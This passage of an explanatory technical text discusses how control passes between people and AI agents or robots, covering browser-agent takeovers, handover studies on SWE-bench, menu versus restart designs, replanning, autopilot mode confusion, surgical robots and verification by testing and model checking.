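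OpenAI does not state what the model sees during these full takeovers, and neither does Google for Gemini in Chrome, although Google's password manager does not share passwords with Gemini. Until the companies clarify this, users have reason to avoid exposing secrets during a full takeover and to tell the agent afterwards what they changed.

Some takeovers fail before the person can hand control back to the agent. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes could not take control because the interface had frozen or the login panel did not appear. On an iPhone, the reviewer did take over to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and the agent then continued and fetched the data.

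Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user also controls the environment. They left open whether an interrupted agent should stop at once or finish its current step, and how it should safely undo actions after a takeover. Stopping at once can be a problem if a user takes over just as the agent submits a booking form, because without the reply neither has confirmation of whether the booking went through.

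Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that when an agent cannot establish the current state, its interface should show that uncertainty. When the person returns, the hotel agent could display "Basket: three nights, previously two" and "Billing address: not checked", and ask whether to continue.

### Reading the files without their history

Files are easier to inspect than a hotel booking or a box with an object hidden at the bottom, because an agent that takes over a programming task can read every line and run the tests. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how well this works when the agent has no account of the earlier work.

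They started from 75 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each solution. One agent began each task, and the researchers stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the program, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 handover points. At each point, a second agent received the same files and one of four kinds of record:

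- the files alone;
- the files and the complete log of the first agent's actions;
- the files and a summary in free prose;
- the files and structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the last test command and the remaining uncertainties.

The first agent always used Qwen, and the second used one of three models, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (the second agent's actions and their results).

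| Record handed over | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Complete log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Prose summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Any record of the earlier work cut the number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the model had to process by 42 to 63%. The median starting prompt was 87,000 characters with the complete log, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes, but the log still reduced the total text processed because the second agent explored less. The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller. The complete log helped all three models, but the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral.

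The solved rates for files alone overstate what the second agents achieved, because in 61 of the 181 cases the first agent's files already passed the tests when the researchers stopped it. A second agent that changed nothing would therefore have scored 34%, almost exactly what Devstral scored with the files alone. The weakest of the three models finished 15 of the 110 incomplete tasks, so Devstral finished at least that many. Since it solved 62 tasks in total, it must have broken at least 14 of the 61 that were already correct. Devstral did not reliably recognize from the files that the work was done.

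Files also leave out what somebody tried and abandoned. Handover took the most events after the first change that followed a failed test. With files alone, the median there was 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. The files contain the change but not the test result that prompted it.

All of these handovers went from one agent to another, so the percentages do not apply to a person's handback. The test was harder in one respect, because an agent that gets its own task back still has its own log up to the takeover and lacks only the person's part. But that part may be harder to recover, since an agent's log is recorded automatically and a person leaves no list of commands and reasons unless software records it or they write it down. KC and Budathoki filled some fields of the structured notes automatically, and a similar tool could list the files a person changed and the tests they ran.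 The person would then only need to add a sentence explaining why. In the study, the second agent was prompted to treat the record as evidence and to check the files before relying on it, which is also sensible when the record comes from a person.

### When the user changes the request

Sometimes the person changes only the goal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents with new messages during 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. A message could add a requirement, correct a mistake in the request, or withdraw a detail. Each message arrived after 60% of the actions the agent had needed for the original request.

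Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%) when the message added a requirement. Without the message, it met the full requirement in 22. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed 36 with the message and 14 without it. When the message corrected the request, most models almost never succeeded without it, since they were carrying out the wrong request. When the message withdrew a detail, it made less difference to success and mainly helped the agents finish sooner.

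Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and few came later. If an agent has not adapted by then, it is probably better for it to ask the user than to carry on. The message barely changed the average number of actions, but the models wrote 38 to 1,699 more tokens (pieces of words) per task. They wasted the most text on tasks they failed with or without the message. In one to five tasks per model, the agent met the full requirement without the message but failed with it.

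The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The comparison runs received only the original, incomplete request, so the results show that agents can use a late message, but not how much worse they do than if they had the full request at the start. The agents also found the web pages exactly as they had left them, so the study tested adapting to a changed goal, not reading a state that a person left.

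### Why users step in, and whether they hand back

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) observed real takeovers as 20 people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks on live websites. The researchers set ten of the tasks, and the participants chose the other ten. People did an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps per task on the set tasks and 0.9 out of 7 on their own.

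Users stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected the agent when it chose the wrong element, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. They enforced preferences that the agent had ignored or that they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some noticed they had a preference only when they saw the agent about to pick another brand. They also took over tasks the agent handled badly, such as using drop-down menus and solving CAPTCHAs, or took control to prevent a mistake they could not undo.

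How an agent should resume depends on why it paused. After a person solves a CAPTCHA, the agent can usually continue where it stopped. If the person corrects its choice of toothpaste brand, the agent has to keep that preference for the rest of the task, or it may put the old brand back in the basket.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often people returned control, counting a handback if the agent took at least one action after the person's part. They sorted participants into four groups using this measure and how often, how much and when people stepped in. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and briefly and nearly always gave control back. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and sometimes gave control back. "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance and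 had only 20 participants, so the groups are better treated as descriptions than as fixed types of user.

The team then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask first. The trained models were 61 to 63% more accurate than the untrained versions, and in a small live trial users rated agents with such a model 36.8% more useful. The predictions do not help the agent continue after the user takes over.

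Designers can easily miss a problem that "takeover" users create, because these users never hand control back to the agent. If one of them finishes a hotel booking by hand and closes the browser, the agent's checkpoint may still contain an unfinished request to book. Anyone who later resumes the run, perhaps by tapping an old notification, could end up with a second room. The agent can prevent this by checking for an existing booking before it continues, and the application can let old checkpoints expire.

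## Choosing between the designs and combining them

The hotel agent uses a restart design when it looks for an existing booking before it continues, and a predefined branch when it asks whether to book the non-refundable room. Other systems can combine the designs in the same way, but the designer first has to know each design's weaknesses.

### Which states each design covers

Four entries on the box robot's menu make the arm move, and each fits one arrangement of the box. With an empty gripper there are 16 arrangements, so the menu covers a quarter of them, while the behaviour tree responds correctly to all 16. A designer could add entries, but a menu with 16 lines is slow to read.

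A menu handles facts the system doesn't test better than a restart design does. If someone leaves a screwdriver in a full box, the restart design's tree closes the lid on it, whereas a person reading the menu may see the screwdriver and take it out first. A restart design can handle unforeseen combinations of the facts it tests. A person choosing from a menu can also handle a fact nobody thought of, provided they notice it and the menu lets them refuse every option.

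### A small risk model

How often would each design continue wrongly? The model below shows what the answer depends on. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that 4% of the states people leave fit no option on the menu. In half of those cases the person picks a wrong option anyway, and in the other half they do the work by hand. When a right option exists, the person still picks a wrong one 1% of the time. The share of wrong continuations is

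*g*·*k* + (1 − *g*)·*m* = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 3.0%,

where *g* is the share of states that fit no option, *k* the chance of a wrong choice in such a state, and *m* the chance of a wrong choice when a right one exists. A restart design that misreads 2% of states would do better.

If adding "none of these" to the menu lowers *k* from a half to a tenth, the share falls to 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 1.4%, and the menu is the better choice.

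| Per 1,000 handbacks | No option fits, wrong one chosen | Right option missed | State misread | Wrong continuations | Work left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 20 | 9.6 | – | 29.6 | 20 |
| Menu with "none of these" | 4 | 9.6 | – | 13.6 | 36 |
| Restart | – | – | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Adding one button to the menu moves it ahead of the restart design, because most of the original menu's errors come from people whose situation it didn't list. Without the button, the menu beats the restart design only if it misses fewer than about 2% of the states people leave, and the button raises that limit to 11%. It also increases the number of jobs the person finishes by hand from 20 to 36 per thousand.

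The comparison also depends heavily on *m*, the rate at which people miss the right option. If *m* is above about 1.7%, the restart design leads again, even against the better menu. An *m* of 1% may be optimistic. The surgeons who judged cutting suggestions on still frames accepted 61% of the wrong ones. If a menu highlighted a recommended option and one recommendation in twenty were wrong, a similar rate would lead people to accept a wrong option about 3% of the time. The 2% for misread states is just as uncertain, since it has to cover cases like the screwdriver as well as camera errors.

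### Replanning and dead ends

The model counts all wrong continuations equally, although closing a lid too early wastes a few seconds and gluing it too early may ruin the box. Planning researchers have studied this difference when comparing conditional plans with replanning. A conditional plan contains a branch for each outcome the planner foresaw, and the machine follows the branch that matches what it observes, whereas in a predefined branching design a person chooses the branch. Replanning means computing a single plan as if every action will go as intended, then computing a new one from the current state when something else happens. A handback is another way for the machine to end up in an unexpected state.

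Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, described a replanner so simple that they called it a strawman. It works in four steps.

1. It rewrites the problem so that nothing is left to chance. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every possible outcome into a separate action that the planner may choose at will.
2. It gives the rewritten problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance.
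3. It carries out the plan.
4. If an unexpected state turns up, it plans again from there, until it reaches the goal.

The version that keeps the most likely outcome won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004, against programs that reasoned about probabilities. Yoon and colleagues later ran the other version on the 135 problems from the 2006 competition, which were divided into nine groups. It did best in five groups and second best in the other four, and it beat the official winner overall.

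The method suits tasks in which a failure only wastes time. If the robot drops a block on the table, it plans again and picks the block up. Problems arise when the task contains dead ends. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked when ignoring probabilities does real harm. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their answer as three conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal, the planner's choices, and not only chance, must affect which route is taken, and one action must make a dead end more likely than another, although both could still lead to the goal.

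Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. The person can call to the many people below, one of whom will certainly put the ladder back, or climb down without it. In the version that Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote for a later competition, the climb is fatal with a probability of 0.4.

A replanner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action assumes that the climb succeeds. Climbing down without the ladder takes one action, while calling for the ladder and then using it takes two, so the replanner chooses the climb and the climber dies 40% of the time. Treating each outcome as a separate action doesn't help, because the planner picks the outcome in which the climber survives. Replanning after a fall is too late because the climber is already dead.

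One fix is to give each outcome a cost of −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability, so that the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to succeed at every step. The climb then costs −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and the ladder costs nothing, so the planner calls for help. But this fix also fails when one of the actions can be retried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that object A lies near the edge of the table. A quick grasp succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise knocks A off and breaks it. A slow grasp succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise leaves A where it was. The slow grasp costs −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so the planner chooses the quick one. Yet four slow attempts would succeed 94% of the time, with no risk of breaking A.

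The competition results only partly followed this pattern. In 2004 both versions of FF-Replan failed most trials on problems with serious dead ends, such as one in which blocks can explode. Still, the version with separate outcomes was the only planner to succeed at all on the exploding blocks, while the planners that reasoned about probabilities failed every trial. In 2006 it did best in three of the five groups with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to its speed on large problems, and add that the newer exploding-block problems rarely required avoiding explosions. It also seems to have had some luck on another group, about driving with unreliable tyres. So a replanner can have a good average record on tasks with dead ends and still be a poor choice when avoiding a dead end is the main difficulty.

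Preparing all the branches in advance can also take a lot of work. If each of ten actions has two possible outcomes, a plan may need a branch for each of 1,024 sequences of outcomes. The tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists safety, lost opportunities and dead ends among the drawbacks of replanning, but calls conditional plans "very difficult". Newer methods fall between the two approaches. *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, by Schmalz, says that leading replanners find a usable solution quickly but cannot guarantee that it leads to the goal, and proposes a replanner that can.

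These planners worked on simulated problems with known probabilities, and the unexpected states arose by chance rather than from a person's actions, but the lesson still applies to restarting after a handback. If every mistake is reversible, the planner only needs to work out the next step from the state the person left. Before an action that could lead to a dead end, it also has to compare the alternatives' chances of success, and one alternative must be asking a person for help, which was the safe choice in the roof example.

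### Checking and changing the program

A designer can check a short menu by reading it, since each entry has one set of assumptions and one result. A restart program needs a test for every kind of state it might encounter. This is easy for the box, because a script can run the behaviour tree on all 16 arrangements in a moment. With twenty facts, testing would take far longer, and a learned policy has no list of facts to go through.

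Programs also change after their first check, and each change can break something that worked. Iovino, Förster and colleagues counted how much a designer has to alter, first in *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2022) and again in a longer study in 2024. The task was to fetch and deliver a cube, and the state machine was the version with the selector state. The table gives the number of elements (boxes and connecting lines in the program's diagram) that each change adds or removes.

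| Change | Behaviour tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tuck the arm in after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| Try a slower, safer drive if the first fails | 2 | 4 |
| Dock when the task is done | 8 | 5 |
| Recharge whenever the battery runs low | 8 | 8 |
| The same recharging, in a task with five cubes | 6 | 26 |

The two designs differ little for small tasks. The last row differs because a robot may need to recharge at any time, so every state in the state machine needs a transition to "recharge". With *n* other action states, the change takes *n* + 4 edits, and the five-cube program had 22 of them. The tree needs one new branch near its root, whatever its size. The state machine's designer also has to add a battery test to the code inside every state, and Iovino and colleagues warn that repeating the same instructions in many places is a source of error.

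Takeover is an addition of the same kind. If a person may step in at any moment, every step needs a transition to "wait for a person". If the designer forgets one of the 22 transitions, nobody can take over during that step.

Making a state machine able to restart takes extra work, even before any later changes, whereas the tree needs no conversion. The plain version of the fetching program, which runs through its steps in order, had 4 transitions. Converting it to the version with the selector took 15 edits and raised the number of transitions to 18.

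All these figures are counts of changes to a diagram. Nobody timed engineers or counted their mistakes, and state machines are more intuitive to write, according to the 2022 study. Its team hoped to find the size of task at which the tree's easier upkeep outweighs that advantage. The two programs also behaved alike on a physical two-armed robot. With either one, when the simulated battery ran low on the way to the delivery point, the robot interrupted the delivery, recharged and then finished it. The choice of notation therefore matters mostly to the people who maintain the program.

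### Predicting what the machine will do next

Iovino and colleagues point out that an operator beside the robot can easily follow a state machine because its transitions limit what can come next. A behaviour tree can jump to any part of the task at any moment, so they expect its operators to need more training. Software that highlights the running part makes the tree easier to follow. Iovino and colleagues did not test either claim on operators.

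Predefined options are predictable only while the person knows which one is active. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The best-documented cases come from aviation, where a pilot selects an autopilot mode from a short list and the autopilot then works out the control movements.

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer at the controls. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported that the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for breaking off a landing and climbing away. The captain noticed and told the first officer to cancel it. The crew continued the approach and engaged the autopilot while the go-around mode was still active.

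To get back down to the approach path, the first officer pushed the control column forward. The autopilot was set to climb, so it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The stabiliser was now working against the pilot's elevators. Disconnecting the autopilot did not help, because the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the engine thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the nose rose past 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

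The commission found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what the autopilot would do if they overrode it. Nothing warned them directly that the stabiliser was far out of position. Airbus had issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard against it in this mode, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

Two years earlier, an Airbus A320 had flown into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators considered confusion between two descent modes that shared one dial to be among the most likely explanations. Setting "33" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times as steep, in the other.

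In both cases the machine did what its mode prescribed. At Nagoya the crew engaged the mode by accident, it stayed on when they tried to continue manually, and the autopilot responded to the pilot's push as it would to a gust of wind. The box robot would do something similar, with less at stake, if it put a cracked A back into the box each time the person took it out.

A takeover should therefore cancel whatever option was active, so that no earlier choice is waiting when the person hands control back. The machine should display the active option in words, along with its next movement. This display matters even more in a restart design than in a menu, because the person never chose the next step and may not expect it. If the person pushes hard against the machine, it should let go, as the bone-cutting arm does when the surgeon pulls it away. The aviation evidence applies only indirectly to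 robots that take turns with people, and pilots have far more training than packing-line workers. But the difference in training is no reason to expect less confusion on a packing line, since even trained pilots lost track of the mode.

### Branches before irreversible steps, restart between them

The two designs fail in different situations, so a designer can use each where its errors are easy to correct. After the handback, the packing robot could run its behaviour tree until just before it glues the lid, announcing each step. If it puts in C when the person wanted to do that, someone can take C out again. Before gluing, it stops at a branch point with the same safeguards as the menu at the handback.

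Adding time to the risk model makes it possible to estimate what this saves (these numbers are invented too). Suppose 100 of 1,000 handbacks come just before the glue, where a wrong continuation wastes 100 minutes, compared with 2 minutes elsewhere. Each question takes 15 seconds, and a job left to the person takes 2 minutes. The menu includes "none of these".

| Minutes lost per 1,000 handbacks | Routine errors | Glue errors | Questions | Work left to the person | Total |
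|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everywhere | 36 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 236 |
| Menu everywhere | 24 | 136 | 250 | 72 | 482 |
| Menu only before the glue | 36 | 136 | 25 | 7 | 204 |

On the 900 routine handbacks, the menu would prevent 12 minutes of errors but add 225 minutes of questions. Before gluing, it would prevent 64 minutes of errors and add 32 minutes of questions. The combined design still loses 136 minutes to gluing errors. Asking the person what is in the box before showing them the camera's reading could reduce that loss, if the robot glues the lid only when the answer and the reading match. If the person is wrong 1% of the time and the robot 2%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1 case in 5,000. They disagree in about 3% of cases, which somebody then rechecks. The errors won't be entirely unrelated, because an object hidden under B misleads both.

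### Planning the transfer along with the task

A designer can also let the machine plan its own requests for help. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein's model, whose live states record who is able to drive where, has two levels for this purpose. The upper level plans the route on a map of roads. Each of its actions consists of a turn and a wish about who should drive next. If the wish is to keep the current driver, the chance of reaching the next place depends only on that driver. If the wish is to change drivers, the model multiplies that chance by

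ρ(⟨*s*, *a*⟩, *â*, *a*′),

the probability that *a*′ ends up in control when *a* is driving in situation *s* and the plan asks for *â*. In other words, the planner does not assume that a transfer will work because it has asked for one.

The lower level supplies ρ. It plans the messages to the driver second by second, based on the time remaining, the last message sent, and noisy sensor readings of what the driver is doing. It can send a more insistent message or abort the transfer, in which case the car pulls over. Wray and colleagues solve this small problem beforehand and give the result to the route planner, which can weigh a difficult transfer against a detour.

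Suppose, with invented figures, that the fast route takes 20 minutes but ends on a road the car cannot drive, so the person has to take over. A failed transfer adds 15 minutes at the roadside. Another route takes 30 minutes, and the car can drive all of it. If the person has a 0.9 probability of responding in time, the fast route takes 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5 minutes on average. If the person is on the phone and the probability drops to 0.2, the average rises to 32 minutes, so the car should take the 30-minute route and not ask the person to drive.

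Most hand-written programs ask for help only when they are stuck. The lower level resembles a predefined branching design, with a short list of messages and one safe exit, while the upper level can work out a new route from any live state. The same structure would suit a handback, with ρ as the probability that the state passes the entry check. A robot that rarely manages to resume halfway through a step could then ask for help earlier, at a point from which it can usually resume.

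### Two levels in surgical robots

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known recent surgical robot with two levels, both of them learned. The upper level generates an instruction in ordinary words from endoscope video, and the lower level turns the instruction into movements. The robot carried out the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal on pig organs.

The write-up *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a robot whose upper level examines the five latest frames every three seconds. The upper level then outputs the next step of the operation, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower level receives the correction if the flag is yes and the next step if it is no, then plans about two seconds of motion.

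According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the robot learned to correct itself from demonstrations in which people deliberately put it into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover and finish. The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Because the designers chose which failures to stage, this training gives a restart design some of the coverage that a menu gets from listing the states a person might leave.

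The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without anyone correcting it. It recovered when the clip applier overshot and when it was about to clip two tubes instead of one. It took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon but moved less and more smoothly. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing.

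The upper level chose the right next step 97% of the time, judged correctly whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and named the right correction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, 97% means about three wrong instructions every five minutes. The operations succeeded anyway, probably because a wrong instruction lasts only until the next decision. This gives little protection during the cut itself, which can be over before then.

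The robot paused automatically for a person to load new clips or swap the clip applier for the cutter, which is a nurse's job in an ordinary operation. These pauses are predefined handovers because they come at fixed points and the person leaves the system in a narrow range of states. Otherwise, the program restarts from the state it observes.

A surgeon can also use the upper level's sentences as a menu. Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, told Medical Design Briefs (which calls the robot STAR, the name of an earlier system) that the robot announces its next step, such as placing a clip on the artery, and the surgeon can confirm it or redirect the robot to the duct first. Surgeons redirected the robot during training, and it learned from their corrections. Nobody needed to do so in the eight final operations, so the results don't show how well the robot continues after a surgeon has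 redirected it or moved the instruments by hand. SRT-H would become a combined design, with few additions, if it required a "yes" before each cut and otherwise continued unprompted.

*SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that moves surgical sponges one at a time into the three slots of a counting tray, in an order fixed in advance instead of learned. A learned policy carries out one subtask until a trained signal stops it. Only then does a vision-language model choose the next subtask, following a written state-machine protocol, and the software logs every choice. SRT-H, by contrast, can change its instruction every three seconds, and the paper warns that a policy that keeps reconsidering its subtask may never finish it. But a robot that decides only at stops reacts later if a person changes something in between. For recovery, the *SurgeCount* program reuses existing skills, such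 as letting go of a sponge and returning to the start position, so the designers did not have to train a separate recovery policy.

Neither study tested a handback in the middle of a step, but a trial on living animals came closer. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned policy removed the appendix from three of four rabbits. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each of the three, including bursts of electric cutting. In the fourth, the policy was due to take over with the left arm in an awkward posture. A separate program that enforces fixed limits on the joint angles stopped the arm before the policy could act on the tissue, so the policy did not have to catch the fault. The camera image could have looked entirely normal, because several arrangements of the joints put the tool in the same place.

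## Testing a handover before use

In the fourth rabbit operation, the awkward posture appeared during surgery. A designer can find many such states that a person might leave earlier by setting them up on purpose, handing control back from each one and recording what the machine does.

### A test procedure for the box robot

The first test cases come from the table of left states made at the start of the design. Its rows describe fairly tidy arrangements, so the tester should add cases where a person has done the work wrongly or left it half-finished. For example, the lid might rest on the rim without closing, B might lean over the edge of the box, or a spare part might lie in A's place.

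1. Write down the right response to each state (continue, repair first or stop) before running anything. Someone other than the programmer should do this, or the answers will have the same gaps as the program.
2. Set up the state by hand, including what the gripper holds and which mode the program is in.
3. Ask the person who will hand back what the robot will do next, and note the answer.
4. Hand control back and film what happens.
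5. Compare the robot's actions with the written response, then open the box and look. *Physical AI* distinguishes an attempted grasp from a confirmed one, because a closed gripper may be holding nothing. The robot's own report that it has finished needs the same check.

Staged states cover only the situations someone thought of. In a further round, people who did not build the robot should take over after a real failed grasp, with no instruction except to sort it out. The states they leave behind should be added to the list of states to test.

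The tester records four results for each handback. A wrong continuation is any action that the written response rules out, even if the robot later finishes the job. A needless stop is a call for help from a state the robot could have handled. The time to continue runs from the handback to the robot's first useful action, not its first movement. The fourth result is whether the person correctly predicted the robot's next action. With a menu, the person has just chosen that action, so the tester should ask about the one after it.

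A test should report needless stops and wrong continuations separately, each as a share of the handbacks where that error was possible. Suppose the robot gets 200 handbacks, 150 from states where it should continue and 50 from states where it should stop. If it stops needlessly in 12 of the 150 (8%) and continues wrongly in 3 of the 50 (6%), a pooled figure of 15 errors in 200 doesn't show that three of them might have hurt someone. The wrong-continuation rate isn't enough on its own either, because a robot that always stopped would score 0%.

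### Bad answers and false readings

The designs also need faults of their own. A menu depends on the person's answer, and a restart depends on the sensors.

| Design | Fault | How to stage it | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | No answer | Leave the menu untouched for an hour | Wait, with the lid open |
| Branching | Late answer | Answer after the expiry time | Discard the answer, take a new picture and ask again |
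| Branching | Wrong answer | Choose "close the lid" with A on the table | Refuse and name the missing object |
| Restart | Frozen camera | Keep sending the last picture from before the takeover | Detect the old time stamp and stop |
| Restart | Object falsely present | Put a look-alike of A in the box | Detect the difference, or ask before gluing |
| Restart | Object falsely missing | Cover A with a cloth inside the box | Call a person after a few failed grasps |

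Some wrong answers will pass every check, such as "close the lid" when a screwdriver is hidden under B. Testing them is still useful because it shows how much damage one bad answer can do. In the Austin school-bus case, telling someone to wrongly answer "no" on a closed track would have shown whether the car drove past the stop arms. For a software agent, the equivalent faults are the duplicate answers and killed processes that Khan used.

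Some false readings are more dangerous than others. The box has 16 arrangements with an empty gripper, and the robot can misread any one of four facts (the places of A, B and C, and the lid), which makes 64 cases. Suppose the misreading lasts until the robot stops. In 24 cases the robot reads a missing object as packed, and the behaviour tree always ends by reporting a finished box with that object left out. In another 24 it reads a packed object as missing and reaches for something that isn't there, so the empty gripper reveals the mistake. The remaining 16 cases concern the lid, and most end with the lid left open or an object pushed against a shut lid. The designer should therefore set the camera software to report "missing" when a reading is uncertain, and use most of the sensor tests to check for false "present" readings.

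### What a number of trials can prove

If the robot passes ten handbacks out of ten, its true success rate could still be about 74%, because a robot that good passes ten in a row with probability 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. That is the usual meaning of "at 95% confidence": the test rules out only those rates at which the result would have had less than a 5% chance. After *n* handbacks without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is

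*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30.

| Handbacks without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

AutoIntervene's perfect scores over ten runs belong in the top row. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 handbacks with no failures, about 4,740 with one failure, or about 6,300 with two. At two minutes each, 3,000 handbacks take 100 hours, which is feasible for a packing robot but hardly for a surgical one. A simulator can easily run this many handbacks, but its results apply to real robots only to the extent that simulated objects slip, jam and fall like real ones.

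If the designer changes the program because of a failure, the earlier handbacks no longer count towards the total, since they tested a different program. The same applies each time a team retrains a learned policy.

Comparing two designs takes even more handbacks. In the invented risk model, the menu with a "none of these" option went wrong in about 1.4% of handbacks and the restart design in 2%. A team would need about 7,300 handbacks with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

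These figures assume that the test handbacks resemble those in real use. A thousand repeats with A on the table don't show how the system handles a screwdriver. It helps to test each kind of state separately and weight the results by how often the state occurs. If one handback in 100 leaves a screwdriver in the box, ten clean trials still allow a 26% failure rate in that state, but this adds at most 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. For a state that makes up half of all handbacks, reaching the same 0.26-point limit takes nearly 600 clean trials. Rare states need fewer trials only where failures in every state do about the same harm. If a rare state could injure someone, it needs as many trials as a common one, or a barrier that makes the trials unnecessary.

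### Checking every sequence instead of sampling

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system's states and transitions and a property the system must have. It explores every sequence of events the description allows. If a sequence breaks the property, the checker prints it.

The description of the version of the box robot that glues the lid could combine the 16 arrangements of the box, seven program states (waiting at the menu, four movements, gluing, finished), three conditions of the person's answer (none, fresh, expired) and whether a hand is within reach. That makes 16 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 672 combinations, which a computer can explore in an instant. The property to check is that the robot never glues unless all three objects are in the box, the answer is fresh and no hand is within reach.

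If the robot glues as soon as the person chooses, the checker finds that the person can take C out after choosing, which is the case the menu's retest guards against. With the retest added, the checker finds that the person can still reach in after the retest. No test before the movement can rule this out, so the robot has to keep testing while it moves and stop if a hand appears. Physical trials could easily miss this case, because the hand would have to arrive in the fraction of a second between the test and the glue.

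The designer also needs a property that requires progress, for example that every handback ends with the robot either continuing or calling a person. Otherwise a robot that never moves would pass. The model can also include false readings. If it lets the camera report anything about A, the checker finds a case where a box is glued without A, and the designer learns that the guarantee depends on that camera.

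The proof covers the description, and the description may differ from the robot. A model without screwdrivers proves nothing about them.

A predefined branching design suits this method because its list of states and transitions is already most of the description. A behaviour tree that tests a few facts is nearly as easy to check. A learned restart is much harder, because even a 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, so nobody can go through all the possible inputs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a guide to choosing verification methods, describes run-time checks for cases where engineers have no adequate model at design time.

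The two can work together. The designer puts the learned policy inside a small state machine, as *HELP* and *SurgeCount* do, and sets the model checker to assume that the policy may propose any movement. The checker then has to prove that the surrounding program blocks every forbidden one. Unlike trial results, this proof still holds after the policy is retrained, because it assumes nothing about the policy. It covers only what the surrounding program can measure, which includes joint angles, speed and a hand near the arm, but not a crack in A.

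In formal work on handovers, the word often means passing an object. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which derives formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress, cites a project that combined model checking, simulation and physical experiments to verify an object handover task in manufacturing. The title refers to FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements in restricted English into logic that a checker can use. In that style, a requirement for the box robot might read "Whenever control returns, the robot shall within 5 seconds satisfy resumed or person called". The paper also notes that an existing set of FRET patterns for mobile robots does not explicitly capture the human team member, and a handback can't be specified without one.

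*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on human-centred cyber-physical systems, models the person's behaviour. ACT-R, a program that simulates human thinking, generates the behaviour, and a learning algorithm condenses it into a finite list of states and transitions. The software then treats the interaction as a game and searches for a strategy that lets the machine keep the system safe against the simulated person. If it finds none, the designers refine the human model or change what the automation can do. In a similar game, Tumova and Dimarogonas restricted the person instead. The 2025 method is for shared control, such as a driver aid that steps in only to prevent a collision, so it would need extending to cover what a person leaves behind after working alone.

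### European law and robot standards

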